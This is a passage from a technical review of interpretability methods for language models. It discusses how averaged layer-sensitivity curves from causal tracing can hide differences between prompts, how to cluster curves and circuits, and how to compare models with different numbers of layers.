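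Comparing the models by thirds alone isn't fair, because LLaMA's least confident third includes facts with probabilities up to 0.60, while LLaDA's stops at 0.41. Park and Jo therefore also sorted the facts into nine bins with the same boundaries for every model, from 0.1 to 1.0. The diffusion model had the lower peak in every bin. LLaDA's peak was 18% to 57% as high as LLaMA's, and Dream's was 41% to 72% as high as Qwen's. They concluded that recall in diffusion models is "genuinely spread across more layers and positions".

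The matched bins are good evidence that confidence isn't the whole explanation. The two models in each pair had nearly equal average probabilities within almost every bin, and the smallest bin contained 32 facts. However, the bins don't match the facts themselves, since each model was tested only on facts it completed correctly. Repeating the comparison on facts that both models in a pair get right would remove that difference.

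### Different depths within each third

The stable position of the peak doesn't show that individual facts peak there. In the 32-layer example, suppose that confidence affects only the height of a prompt's curve, which is 0.6 in the least confident third, 0.8 in the middle third and 1.0 in the most confident. In each third, the peaks are spread evenly over layers 8 to 24. The three averages are then plateaus over the same layers, with heights of 0.13, 0.18 and 0.22, even though the peaks of single prompts are up to 16 layers apart.

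Park and Jo report no widths or peak depths for single facts, and their figures for the thirds and bins are heights of averaged curves. A low average could come from individual curves that are broad, that peak at different layers, or that are lower at every layer. It could also come from a mix of facts, some with a strong effect at the last subject token and others with almost none.

Their supporting tests leave the same possibilities open. One estimated the importance of each MLP from gradients, and the other set MLP outputs to zero in ten-layer windows. Both results closely followed causal tracing across layers, with rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.98. But all three methods averaged over facts, so while their agreement is evidence that the region matters, facts with different peak depths could produce the same agreement.

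The strongest effect may vary in token position as well as depth. When Park and Jo traced three more pairs of models, the strongest effect in the small diffusion model DiffuGPT was at the first token of the subject instead of the last. If the decisive token also varies between facts, as "Mitsubishi Electric" suggests it can, this variation would also lower the average at the last token.

### Can shifted peaks explain the whole difference?

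Averaging over facts that peak at different layers probably doesn't explain LLaDA's low curve, if the reported peaks come from ten-layer windows. LLaDA has 32 layers, so four windows can cover it. Suppose each fact depends on one layer at the last subject token, restoring that layer recovers the whole answer, and restoring other layers does no harm. At least one of the four windows must then contain the right layer for a quarter or more of the facts, so the averaged curve would have to reach at least 25%. But LLaDA's peak was between 14% and 23% in seven of the nine confidence bins. For many facts, then, restoring any one window at that token must recover much less than the whole answer.

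This limit doesn't apply if the peaks come from restoring the residual stream at one layer at a time, which Park and Jo also did. The limit leaves more room for shifted peaks in Dream, whose averages were between 28% and 67%.

Guo, Mao and Guo (2026) also traced LLaDA, and their paper *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* gives stronger evidence that single facts use several layers. They corrupted the prompt by masking the subject, which is closer to the model's training than adding noise. Restoring any one layer's MLP had an average effect of at most about 0.03, so the separate effects for layers 1 to 8 add up to at most about 0.24. Restoring all eight MLPs together had an effect of 0.78.

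If each fact depended on only one of those eight MLPs, the separate averages would add up to the joint average, however the facts were distributed among the layers. They add up to less than a third of it, so at least some facts, and probably most, need several of these MLPs restored together. The averages can rule out the one-layer explanation because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages, but they don't show how many layers a typical fact needs or whether different facts need the same ones.

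This result also does not show that recall is more distributed in diffusion models than in autoregressive ones. Restoring single MLPs did almost nothing in GPT-2 XL either, and most of the facts that Hochman and colleagues traced in autoregressive models needed several layers. Most of those facts also had an alternative, usually deeper and longer, set of layers that was sufficient. To support the comparison, a researcher would have to measure individual facts in both kinds of model.

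Prompt wording is also worth testing in diffusion models. Guo and colleagues found that attention in layer 0 of LLaDA carries the wording of the relation, such as "was born in", into the subject's tokens. When they let the subject's tokens attend only to the relation, 84% of that attention layer's effect remained. If the early MLPs receive a different state for each wording, the same fact might peak at different layers depending on the wording. Tracing several wordings of each fact would show whether this happens, but splitting by confidence wouldn't.

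Park and Jo calculated the recovered share for each fact before averaging, so their existing runs could provide the standard deviation at each layer and a first estimate of each fact's peak depth. Once repeat traces had confirmed the peaks, comparing the curves within each confidence bin would test whether the diffusion models have broader curves for individual facts or peaks scattered more widely across layers.

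## Clustering prompts by the shape of their curves

Sometimes no known property of the prompts explains why their curves differ. A researcher can then group the prompts by the curves themselves:

1. Scale each prompt's curve by its total.
2. Choose a measure of the distance between two curves.
3. Choose a clustering method and a number of groups.
4. Check the groups on measurements and prompts that played no part in forming them.

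Clustering software returns groups for almost any data, so most of the difficulty is in the last two steps. But a poor choice of distance measure can spoil the result before those steps begin.

### Distances between curves

Most clustering software uses Euclidean distance by default. It squares the difference between two curves at each layer, adds up the squares and takes the square root. Once two narrow peaks no longer overlap, moving them further apart doesn't change the Euclidean distance, which then depends only on their shapes.

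Earth mover's distance does take account of how far apart they are. It treats each scaled curve as a pile of earth and measures the least work needed to turn one pile into the other, where moving the whole pile by one layer costs 1. If $P(l)$ and $Q(l)$ are the running totals of two scaled curves up to layer $l$, the distance is

$$\sum_l |P(l) - Q(l)|.$$

For two prompts from the 32-layer example, the distances are:

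| Layers between the peaks | Euclidean distance | Earth mover's distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 4 |
| 8 | 0.61 | 8 |
| 15 | 0.61 | 15 |

Suppose the prompts form three equal groups with peaks at layers 6, 14 and 27, and the researcher asks for two groups. With Euclidean distance, the three groups are equally far apart, so which two merge depends on noise. With earth mover's distance, the groups at layers 6 and 14 merge.

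Earth mover's distance also depends on the width of the curves. A narrow curve at layer 16 is 3.1 from a curve that is flat over layers 8 to 24, about as far as it is from another narrow curve at layer 19. The distance makes sense only for curves without negative values. If the noise is 0.1 and the researcher sets negative effects to zero, the remaining noise makes up about a quarter of a narrow curve's total and pulls its centre of mass about a quarter of the way towards the middle of the model, so it is worth averaging repeated measurements first.

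Another option is to reduce each curve to its centre of mass and its effective number of layers, and cluster on those two numbers. This keeps depth and width separate and is easy to plot. But it would group the earlier curve with two peaks with the broad curves centred on layer 16.

The choice of distance also limits the choice of clustering method. K-means represents each group by an ordinary average, which suits Euclidean distance, so it works for depth and width. For earth mover's distance, average-linkage clustering is a better choice because it needs only the distances between pairs of prompts. It starts with every prompt in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups whose members are closest on average.

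### Three groups from an even spread

In the 32-layer example, the peaks are spread evenly from layer 8 to layer 24, so there are no groups to find. Running k-means on the peak depths produces groups anyway. The method assigns each prompt to the nearest of $k$ centres, moves each centre to the mean of its prompts, and repeats until nothing changes. With $k = 3$, it cuts the range into three equal parts, centred near layers 10.7, 16 and 21.3. (Those figures treat depth as continuous. With whole layers, the parts can't be exactly equal and the centres shift slightly.)

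The boundaries between the three groups are arbitrary, although the result looks convincing. The groups account for 89% of the variance in depth, and averaging the curves within each group gives three distinct humps about 0.5 high, whereas the overall average was a plateau at 0.18. But prompts that peak at layers 13 and 14 can land in different groups, while prompts that peak at layers 8 and 13 share one.

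Choosing the number of groups by looking for an "elbow" doesn't solve this. The spread within groups tends to fall as the number of groups rises, and Tibshirani and Walther (2005) describe the "statistical folklore" that the right number is at the elbow, where the fall flattens. In the example, the variance left within groups is 25% of the total with two groups, 11% with three and 6% with four. Someone looking for an elbow might choose two or three groups, although the prompts form a single continuous range.

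### The gap statistic

A better method compares the spread within groups with the spread that the same clustering would leave in data without any groups. Tibshirani, Walther and Hastie (2001), in *Estimating the number of clusters in a data set*, proposed this comparison and called it the gap statistic:

$$\text{Gap}(k) = E^*[\log W_k] - \log W_k.$$

For k-means, $W_k$ is the sum of squared distances from each prompt to the centre of its group. $E^*$ is the average over simulated reference data, often spread evenly over the range of the real data. The usual rule, set out in *A Data-Driven Approach to Estimating the Number of Clusters in Hierarchical Clustering* (2016), is to choose the smallest $k$ for which $\text{Gap}(k) \ge \text{Gap}(k+1) - s_{k+1}$, where $s_{k+1}$ is the standard error from the simulation.

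The table compares the evenly spread depths with three real groups of equal size. Each real group is one layer wide and centred on a different one of the three depths that k-means found in the even spread.

| Number of groups | Gap, even spread | Gap, three real groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.52 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.53 |
| 3 | 0 | 2.72 |
| 4 | 0 | 2.43 |

The evenly spread data look just like the reference, so the gap is about zero at every $k$ and the rule correctly picks one group. For the real groups, the gap rises sharply at three, but the rule again picks one because the gap is slightly higher for one group than for two. Plotting the gap for every $k$ is therefore safer than reporting only the number the rule picks.

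*A comparison of Gap statistic definitions with and without logarithm function* (2011) cites earlier reports that the gap statistic tends to overestimate the number of groups and may fail when some groups are denser than others.

Peak depths recorded as whole layers also take only 17 values in the example, so 17 groups would fit them perfectly. The centre of mass avoids this problem because it can fall between layers.

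### Testing for more than one peak in the depths

A researcher can also test whether the distribution of depths has more than one mode, which here means a peak in the number of prompts at each depth, not a peak in a curve. *The Dip Test of Unimodality* (Hartigan and Hartigan, 1985) introduced the dip test, which starts from the share of prompts at or below each depth. The test finds the single-mode distribution closest to those shares and measures the largest difference between the two.

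The dip test uses the uniform distribution as its reference because, in large samples, it is the single-mode distribution most likely to produce a large dip by chance. The evenly spread depths in the example are therefore the borderline case, and a test at the 5% level would wrongly find several modes in about 5% of such samples. Whole-layer depths are again a problem, because with enough prompts each layer counts as a separate small mode.

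CRAN's *Package {diptest}*, the manual for an R version of the dip test, explains that the test starts by assuming a single mode. A non-significant result may therefore mean only that there were too few prompts. Distinct groups can also overlap enough to produce a single mode. If two groups of equal size have bell-shaped depth distributions, each with a standard deviation of 2 layers, their combined distribution has one mode unless their centres are more than 4 layers apart. Chasani and Likas (2020), in *The UU-test for Statistical Modeling of Unimodal Data*, offer another test for a single mode and list choosing the number of clusters among its uses.

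### Stability and random partitions

Groups that come from noise should disappear in new measurements. To test for this, a researcher can form the groups from half of each prompt's measurements, then reassign each prompt using the held-out half. If the curves are flat, their peak depths are random, and with three equal groups only about a third of the prompts would land in the same group twice. In the 32-layer example, nearly all the prompts would land in the same group twice, except some near a boundary.

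The groups in this example would also be stable across new samples of prompts. If k-means were run on two separate samples of 1,000 prompts, the centres would typically differ by less than a third of a layer, and the two results would put about 97% of prompts in the same group. This happens because an even range has one best division into three parts, and k-means finds nearly the same division each time. A stability test can therefore rule out groups made of noise, but it can't show whether the groups are separate or were cut from a continuum.

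Another common check compares the clusters with random partitions, made by shuffling the group labels, as is done for a split by a known property. If the comparison uses depth, the even spread passes easily, because the clusters account for 89% of the variance in depth and random groups account for almost none. Random partitions are more useful for testing something the clustering did not use, such as whether an intervention chosen for one group works worse on the others. To tell separate groups from a continuum, the researcher needs to simulate a continuum with the same noise as the real data and analyse it in the same way.

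It is easy to confuse whether single prompts have narrow curves with whether their depths form separate groups. The prompts in the 32-layer example have narrow curves but no groups, while the earlier prompts, with flat effects over either layers 8 to 15 or layers 16 to 23, form two clear groups without any narrow peaks. Held-out heights and widths show whether the curves are narrow. Showing that the depths form groups requires a distribution with few prompts between the groups, from a dataset that doesn't itself leave out the intermediate cases.

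### One circuit for two tasks

Researchers have tested this kind of clustering on circuits. A circuit is a set of components, such as attention heads and MLPs, and the connections between them, that accounts for a particular behaviour. To find one, researchers typically estimate each connection's effect on the answer for every prompt, average these attribution scores over the dataset, and keep the connections with the highest averages. Averaging the scores can merge different mechanisms, just as averaging layer-sensitivity curves can merge different peaks.

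Rai, Geva and Yao demonstrated this in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* by deliberately mixing tasks. One mixture combined addition with entity binding, in which the model is given a list such as "The medicine is in box D, the rose is in box C" and must output the contents of one box. They kept 5% of the connections in Llama 3.1 8B as the circuit and measured how much of the full model's logit difference it preserved. A score of 1 matches the full model, and 0 is no better than having no circuit.

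| Circuit found on | Score on addition | Score on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| An equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither task's circuit works for the other task, but the mixed circuit works for both. The mixed circuit is largely a combination of the other two. Of its connections, 28% appear in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. The high scores alone would give a researcher no reason to suspect two mechanisms.

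The result held for all ten combinations of model and task pair tested with the main attribution method. The mixed circuits never scored below 0.46 on either task, but when one task's circuit was used on the other task, 13 of the 20 scores were below 0.30. With a cruder method, the pattern appeared in seven of nine combinations. In one of the exceptions, the mixed circuit scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding, so mixing does not always produce a circuit that works for both tasks.

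### Variants of the same task

Within a single task, the differences were less clear. Rai and colleagues varied the wording, the difficulty or the kind of names in four tasks and found a circuit for each variant. They then tested, in 136 pairs, whether one variant's circuit also worked on another variant. They counted a circuit as failing if it scored lower than the variant's own circuit by more than they would expect from differences between samples of test prompts.

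Both circuits transferred in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. One-way transfer is hard to interpret, because one mechanism may include the other or the two may partly overlap. The seven pairs in which neither circuit transferred are the best evidence for different mechanisms, though some are marginal. In Qwen2.5 7B, the circuit for the fourth item in a list scored 30.1 points too low on the eighth, but the circuit for the eighth scored only 5.9 points too low on the fourth, just above the threshold of 5.3. The threshold also doesn't account for variation in the circuits themselves. Circuits from two separate halves of the same variant's prompts shared only 58% of their combined connections.

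Rai and colleagues tested whether clustering could find these differences without labels. They listed the connections that carried 99% of each prompt's attribution, reduced the lists to 20 dimensions, and ran k-means. When the data mixed several tasks, the gap statistic gave 7 groups in two models and 11 in the third, and every group contained prompts from only one task.

However, on mixtures of two or three variants of one task, the gap statistic returned a median of 10 groups. The number of groups was therefore set to the number of variants, which a researcher looking for unknown groups could not do. That number may also be wrong, because several variants can share a mechanism and one variant can use several mechanisms.

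With the number of clusters fixed, the clusters largely separated the variants in all seven pairs. For the John-and-Mary task, every prompt fell into a cluster dominated by its own variant. For entity binding, 87–99% did, compared with 50% under random assignment. Rai and colleagues then found a new circuit for each cluster. In four of the seven pairs, different clusters' circuits clearly worked for different variants, and in a fifth the pattern was weaker. Random partitions produced such a pattern in two pairs. On the other 129 pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random partitions, so it worked mainly where the variants differed most.

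One set of variants looks more like a continuum. Each variant asked for the item at a different position in an eight-item list. In Qwen2.5, the circuits for neighbouring positions overlapped by 0.60 to 0.76, measured as shared connections divided by all connections in either circuit. The overlap fell steadily with distance, to 0.41 between the first and eighth positions. Clustering isolated those two positions and mixed the six in between, which could easily happen in a continuum because an end position has close neighbours on only one side.

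The scores suggest a sharper break at the end of the list. The circuit for the first position scored 0.80 on its own prompts and 0.68 on prompts for the seventh position, but only 0.27 on prompts for the eighth. The circuits' connections may therefore change gradually while their performance changes more abruptly.

### Circuits that group by template

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces a circuit for each prompt from a single run of the model. The method works backwards from the answer to find which signals from earlier components made each attention head attend where it did.

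They built 3,000 John-and-Mary prompts, 100 for each combination of 15 wordings and two orders of the names, and traced the circuits for those that the model answered correctly. They then grouped the circuits by average-linkage clustering, using the Jaccard distance, which is 1 minus the overlap measure that Rai and colleagues used. In GPT-2 Small, the circuits formed two groups that matched the order of the names. In Pythia-160M, they formed smaller groups that matched the wording. In Gemma 2 2B, the groups tended to separate the two orders, but several contained both.

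The groups became clearer as the description of a circuit became more detailed. Listing only the components separated the groups least, and adding the connections separated them more. The clearest groups came from also recording the direction in the residual stream that carried each signal.

A layer-sensitivity curve contains less detail than any of these descriptions. In GPT-2 Small, one name mover in layer 9 is active for both orders of the names but receives different signals in each. When the right name comes second, four earlier heads mark it as the second item in a pair. When the right name comes first, the name mover relies on more general cues about sentence structure. If this head dominated the effect, the layer-sensitivity curves could peak at layer 9 for both orders, even though the circuits form two clear groups.

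The dataset may also exaggerate how separate the groups are. Franco and colleagues used fixed templates, so no prompts fell halfway between two wordings or two orders of names. Ordinary text is more varied and might fill the gaps between groups.

### Do most prompts use the same components?

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, give evidence that prompts within a task differ much less. They studied six tasks in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, using 1,000 prompts per task. For each prompt, they kept the 10% of attention heads and whole MLP blocks with the highest attribution scores as its circuit. They then measured the share of each prompt's circuit made up of components that appeared in at least half of the task's circuits.

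The median share was 88.6%. Repeating the analysis with individual neurons inside the MLPs gave only 3.9%. A second attribution method gave 78.4% and 4.5%, respectively. So most prompts in a task appear to rely on the same heads and MLP blocks, but on very different neurons within those blocks.

The high figure for components is weaker evidence against peaks that move between layers than it appears, because much of the agreement in Gemma 2 2B is nearly automatic. Each circuit had 24 components, and on average 20 to 24 of them were MLP blocks, of which the model has only 26. If each prompt's circuit left out a few blocks at random, every block would still appear in more than three quarters of the circuits, and the shared components would make up at least 83% of each circuit. The actual figure was 91–100%.

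This can't explain all of the agreement. Circuits in Llama 3.2 3B had 70 components, but the model has only 28 MLP blocks, so MLP blocks could make up at most 40% of a circuit. The median across all five models is too high to come from the two Gemma models alone, so at least some tasks in the other models must reuse many of the same heads.

Even if two prompts had identical circuits, their peaks could be at different layers, because a circuit includes the top 10% of components regardless of how large each one's effect is. One prompt could have its largest effect at layer 8 and the other at layer 20, with the components at both layers in the top 10% for both prompts. Low agreement between neurons doesn't prove that peaks shift either. An intervention on a whole MLP changes all its neurons together, so two prompts that use different neurons in the same layers could have identical layer-sensitivity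 curves.

The choice of attribution method also matters. Li and Subramani found that their two methods produced component circuits for the same task with an average overlap of only 0.23. Circuits for two different tasks, both found with the main method, overlapped more, at 0.56.

### From components to layers

All three studies compare attributions for components or connections, so none of them shows whether peak depths form groups. Their measures of distance between circuits are also unsuitable for that question, because Jaccard distance, like Euclidean distance, is the same for two circuits with nothing in common whether their components are in neighbouring layers or at opposite ends of the model.

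But the same data could give a first answer if a study has saved a separate attribution score for every component on every prompt. Adding up the scores within each layer gives an approximate layer-sensitivity curve for each prompt. A researcher could then cluster these curves by earth mover's distance and compare the result with a simulated continuum. Attribution scores are estimates, and the combined effect of several components often differs from the sum of their separate effects, so it would be worth checking the locations of the peaks by intervening directly on the layers for a sample of prompts.

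## Comparing curves across models with different numbers of layers

Layer 10 is near the end of a 12-layer model and near the start of an 80-layer one. To compare curves across models, researchers usually replace the layer number with relative depth, which is the layer number divided by the total number of layers. Averaging the rescaled curves can create a plateau that no single model has. Whether the rescaling is justified depends on where computations move as models get deeper.

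### Relative depth and its assumption

If a model has $L$ layers numbered from 1, the relative depth of layer $l$ is $l/L$. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) use an equivalent formula in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, numbering layers from 0 and adding 1 before dividing. Variengien and Winsor (2025), in *Look Before You Leap*, instead put the first layer at 0 and the last at 1, so the first layer of a 12-layer model is at 0 rather than 0.08. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) counts depth in units such as transformer blocks and notes that even the last unit is not the same in every model.

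Relative depth lines up the same computations across models only if a deeper model spreads the same sequence over more layers. A 48-layer model would then do at layer 24 what a 24-layer model does at layer 12. But some computations may take a fixed number of layers, or happen at a fixed distance from the input or output. For example, joining the pieces of a split word might take the first two or three layers in a model of any depth.

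With peak depths $c$ from several models, a researcher can fit the line

$$c = a + bL.$$

If the computation stretches in proportion to the number of layers, $a$ is about zero and $b$ is the relative depth of the peak. If the computation stays at a fixed distance from one end of the model, $b$ is 0 when that end is the input and 1 when it is the output. The fit needs models of at least three different depths, because a line fits any two points perfectly. Including two models with the same number of layers also helps, because any difference between their peaks must come from something other than the number of layers.

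### A plateau made by the wrong axis

Suppose a computation peaks at layer 10 in three models with 24, 32 and 48 layers, which puts the peaks at relative depths of 0.42, 0.31 and 0.21. Suppose also that each model's curve has the shape from the 32-layer example, with a height of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 1.5 layers. Averaging the curves by relative depth gives an uneven plateau that stays between 0.22 and 0.35 from relative depth 0.20 to 0.43. If they are averaged by layer number instead, the curves coincide and the average peaks at 0.8.

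It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and average by layer number when the peaks line up by relative depth. A computation at relative depth 0.4 in all three models peaks near layers 10, 13 and 19, so the average spreads it out. Plotting each model separately against both layer number and relative depth avoids either mistake, and the axis on which the peaks line up better is the one to use for the average.

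A fixed tracing window also distorts the comparison because it covers a larger share of a shallower model. Ten layers are 31% of a 32-layer model but 12.5% of an 80-layer one. A window of that size can spread a single-layer effect to a width of 2.9 layers, which is 9% of the smaller model's depth and 3.6% of the larger one's. The larger model would then seem to have the sharper peak even if each effect came from a single layer.

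### Testing how widths grow with depth

Comparing models can also help separate shifted peaks from a distributed effect. Dividing the earlier rule for widths by $L^2$ gives

$$\left(\frac{W}{L}\right)^2 = \left(\frac{w}{L}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{\sigma_c}{L}\right)^2.$$

Suppose each prompt's curve keeps the same width $w$, measured in layers, while the spread of the peak depths, $\sigma_c$, grows in proportion to the number of layers $L$. As $L$ grows, the first term on the right shrinks and the second stays the same. If the peaks are already narrow, the second term makes up most of the total, so the averaged plateau keeps nearly the same relative width even though each prompt's curve covers a smaller fraction of the model.

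The table applies this to the 32-layer example and a model twice as deep. All widths are standard deviations as a fraction of depth.

| Case | Averaged curve, 32 layers | Averaged curve, 64 layers | Single prompt, 32 layers | Single prompt, 64 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted peaks, fixed width in layers | 0.160 | 0.155 | 0.047 | 0.023 |
| Shifted peaks that stretch | 0.160 | 0.160 | 0.047 | 0.047 |
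| Distributed effect that stretches | 0.160 | 0.160 | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| Distributed effect, fixed number of layers | 0.160 | 0.080 | 0.160 | 0.080 |

The averaged curves hardly differ between the first three cases, but at 64 layers the single-prompt widths differ by up to a factor of seven. If the effect is distributed in the same way on every prompt, each prompt's curve is as wide as the average, whether or not both widen with depth. Single-prompt curves that span the same fraction of the layers in every model are not enough to show that the effect is distributed in this way, because narrow peaks can also widen in proportion to depth. The researcher has to compare the single-prompt width with the averaged width in each model.

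The height of the plateau is less useful. In the first case, it falls from 0.18 to about 0.09 because the peaks are spread over twice as many layers and are no wider than before. The plateau from a distributed effect would fall by the same amount if each layer in the deeper model contributed half as much.

This test needs single-layer interventions or windows that grow with the number of layers. With a ten-layer window in both models, the single-prompt width in the second case would fall from 0.101 to 0.065, and stretching peaks would appear to have a roughly fixed width in layers. The test also needs prompts that both models answer correctly. The full set that the larger model answers correctly would usually be more varied, and its peaks could spread out for that reason alone.

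### What registration can remove

Using relative depth is a simple form of registration, which stretches or squeezes each curve's horizontal axis until chosen landmarks line up. It lines up only the two ends of the model. A researcher could add a landmark in between, such as the layer where attention carries information about the subject to the last token.

If the landmark is each prompt's own peak, registration removes the differences in peak depth that the researcher wanted to measure. It also distorts the peaks' widths. If a prompt in the 32-layer example peaks at layer 8, moving that peak to layer 16 while keeping the ends fixed doubles the spacing between layers before the peak and reduces it by a third after the peak. A standard deviation of 1.5 layers then becomes 3 before the peak and 1 after it. Noise can also create a false landmark, as it can when curves are aligned on their highest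 layers.

Aligning whole models by their averaged peaks has a similar drawback, because once the peaks coincide, we can no longer tell whether they were originally at the same layer or at the same fraction of depth.

It is safer to use separate measurements to choose how to stretch each model's layer axis, then apply the same stretch to all of that model's prompts. This preserves differences between prompts. One way to choose the stretch is to find which layers of two models have similar internal states.

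### Which layers have similar states?

Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, compared 24 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They ran each model on 2,048 web texts and recorded the state at the last token after every layer. At each layer, they found the ten other texts with the states most similar to each text's, then measured how many of these neighbours two layers shared. In every pair of models, this overlap was significantly higher along a diagonal from the first layers of both models to the last.

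The diagonal need not be straight. In Wolfram and Schein's opening example, layer 10 of Llama 3.1 8B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B shared seven of one text's ten neighbours. Llama has 32 layers and Gemma has 42, so these layers are at relative depths of 0.31 and 0.48. Llama's layer 30 and Gemma's layer 40, which shared six neighbours, are both at about 0.95. This is only one text, and these layers may not be each other's best matches, but it shows that layers at quite different relative depths can have similar states. Wolfram and Schein describe the shared sequence as "stretched and squeezed" to fit each model.

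Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, tested the same idea by training linear maps to predict each layer of the 48-layer Qwen2.5 14B from each layer of the 28-layer Qwen2.5 1.5B. The maps worked best between layers at about the same relative depth. They concluded that the larger model is more likely a stretched version of the smaller one than a model that does entirely new computations. They tested only this pair of models because training the maps took 80 GPU-days.

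A diagonal is good evidence that models go through similar states in a similar order, but weaker evidence that every computation stretches in proportion to model depth. If everything stretched, layer 5 of the smaller Qwen model would match about layer 9 of the larger one. It would instead match the larger model's layer 5 if the first few computations took a fixed number of layers. A difference of four layers is easy to miss in a plot of 28 by 48 cells. Both studies also aggregate results over many texts and involve no intervention, so neither shows where a single prompt's output is most sensitive.

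### The middle stretches, but the ends may not

Hu, Zhou and Zhang report numbers for three model depths in the Qwen2.5 family, using two main kinds of measurement. They measured the cosine similarity between what a layer adds and the residual stream, which is negative when the layer mostly erases what is in the stream and positive when it strengthens it. They also used the logit lens, which converts the state after a layer into a prediction as if no layers followed. The table shows the layer, counting from 1, where the instruction-tuned models switched from erasing to strengthening, and the layer where the logit lens first shared more than 30% of its top five tokens with the final prediction. The prompts were school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset.

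| Model | Layers | Switch to strengthening | Prediction begins to match | Layers left after the match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 28 | 21 (0.75) | 24 (0.86) | 4 |
| 7B | 28 | 21 (0.75) | 27 (0.96) | 1 |
| 14B | 48 | 33 (0.69) | 46 (0.96) | 2 |
| 32B | 64 | 47 (0.73) | 61 (0.95) | 3 |

The switch occurs at a later layer in models with more layers. A line through the four points has a slope of 0.71 and an intercept of 0.8 layers, close to what a constant relative depth would give. The switch's layer number more than doubles from the smallest model to the largest, which rules out a switch at a fixed distance from the input.

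The match with the final prediction is harder to interpret. With all the models included, the slope is 0.99 and the intercept is −2.1, which looks like a fixed distance of about two layers from the output. Without the 1.5B model, they change to 0.94 and 0.6, which looks like stretching instead. The two explanations are hard to tell apart this close to the output because their predictions differ by less than two layers across these models, while the two 28-layer models differ from each other by three.

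These measures can also be unstable, as Hu, Zhou and Zhang acknowledge. Their second logit-lens measure was based on how far the prediction was from the final one. In a 1.5B model trained for long reasoning, the transition by this measure came at relative depth 0.75 for one set of questions and 0.07 for another. *A Closer Look into LLMs for Table Understanding* (2026) applied the 30% criterion to questions about tables and found that most models reached it at 75–90% of their depth. That range is too wide to distinguish stretching from a fixed distance.

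Relative depth is most doubtful at the ends of the model. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted each layer in turn, or swapped it with its neighbour, in GPT-2 and Pythia models with 12 to 48 layers. The middle layers were highly robust to these changes, but deleting or swapping the first layer was catastrophic at every model size. The paper describes the first layer as an extension of the embedding. On a relative axis, this layer takes up 8% of GPT-2 small but 2% of GPT-2 XL, so averaging curves across models would blur its effect.

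The positions of other features in the same study did seem to scale with the number of layers. Lad and colleagues counted "prediction neurons", which raise the probability of particular next tokens. Across 11 models, these appeared around the midpoint and were most common at about 85% of depth, which is about two layers from the end in the 12-layer model and about seven in the 48-layer model.

They propose four overlapping stages, from joining tokens into words and names to sharpening the final prediction. All their measures combine many tokens from a set of one million. They warn that this may average out effects on particular kinds of token, so two tokens in the same model could reach a stage at quite different layers without the measures showing it.

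### Interventions on models of different depth

In their main intervention, Csordás and colleagues skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the work of later layers changed. In Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, skipping a layer in the second half affected later tokens much less than skipping one in the first half. This suggests that the boundary stays at a similar relative depth as the number of layers grows. But each value is the maximum over ten maths problems and their tokens, and a maximum hides differences between prompts even more than a mean does. In the 32-layer example, the maximum over enough prompts would be 0.8 at every layer from 8 to 24, so the whole range would look as important as a single prompt's peak.

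They also tested a few single prompts by replacing one token's state at one layer with an uninformative average and checking whether the answer changed. On a simple arithmetic problem, every token mattered until about the middle of the model, in both the 32-layer Llama 3.1 8B and the 80-layer 70B version. This is direct evidence, though from very few prompts, that the depth of a boundary can scale with the number of layers on a single prompt. The test measures the depth at which information stops being needed, so it doesn't show how wide the effect of any one computation is.

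Meng and colleagues repeated their averaged traces of factual recall on GPT-2 Medium and Large, GPT-J and the 44-layer GPT-NeoX. MLPs at the last subject token were important in all of them, though the layers differed between models. Early attention at that token mattered more in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX than in GPT-2 XL. Meng and colleagues suggest that a shallower model may have to process the subject's name in a layer or two because it has too few layers to spread the work out.

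Depth is a plausible explanation for GPT-J, which has 28 layers, but less so for GPT-NeoX, which has 44, only four fewer than GPT-2 XL. The two newer models also differ from GPT-2 XL in their internal structure. Comparing early attention in GPT-2 Medium, Large and XL, which have the same design but 24, 36 and 48 layers, would better test whether depth is responsible.

### Retrieval in 18 models

Variengien and Winsor applied a more controlled intervention to a wider range of models, 18 from four families, ranging from GPT-2 small to Llama 2 70B. They used 15 tasks in which the answer depends on a request and a context. In one task, the prompt contains a story and a question about it, such as which city it takes place in.

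One experiment ran a model on two prompts with different stories and questions, and copied the residual stream at the last token from the first prompt's run into the second's. Copying it at an early layer changed nothing. Copying it at a late layer made the model give the first prompt's answer. Copying it at a layer in between made the model answer the first prompt's question using the second prompt's story. The probability of this mixed answer was at least 70% of the model's usual probability for a correct answer in 98 of 106 combinations of model and task.

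On the story task, every model had a run of layers, within about 40–80% of its depth, where the mixed answer reached more than 80% of that usual probability. That range starts at layer 5 in a 12-layer model and layer 32 in an 80-layer one, so the run can't begin at the same layer number in every model. But the range is wide enough that models could still differ considerably.

Each curve is an average over 100 pairs of prompts, but some curves still show a good deal about single prompts. In Pythia-2.8B, which has 32 layers, the accuracy of the mixed answer jumped from chance to the model's normal level between layers 14 and 15. The average can rise this steeply only if nearly all the pairs switch between those two layers. Because accuracy depends only on the most likely token, a gradual change in one prompt can look sudden, but prompts that switch at different layers would still spread the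 rise in the average over several layers. Sudden switches at different layers in different prompts therefore don't explain the curve for this task, where the prompts follow a template.

The later boundary was less sharp. The mixed answer was strongest at layer 16, but the first prompt's answer did not fully take over until layer 27. The change could be gradual in every prompt, or each prompt could change abruptly at a different layer. As with other replacements of the residual stream, the long run of layers where the replacement works shows only where the model holds the request.

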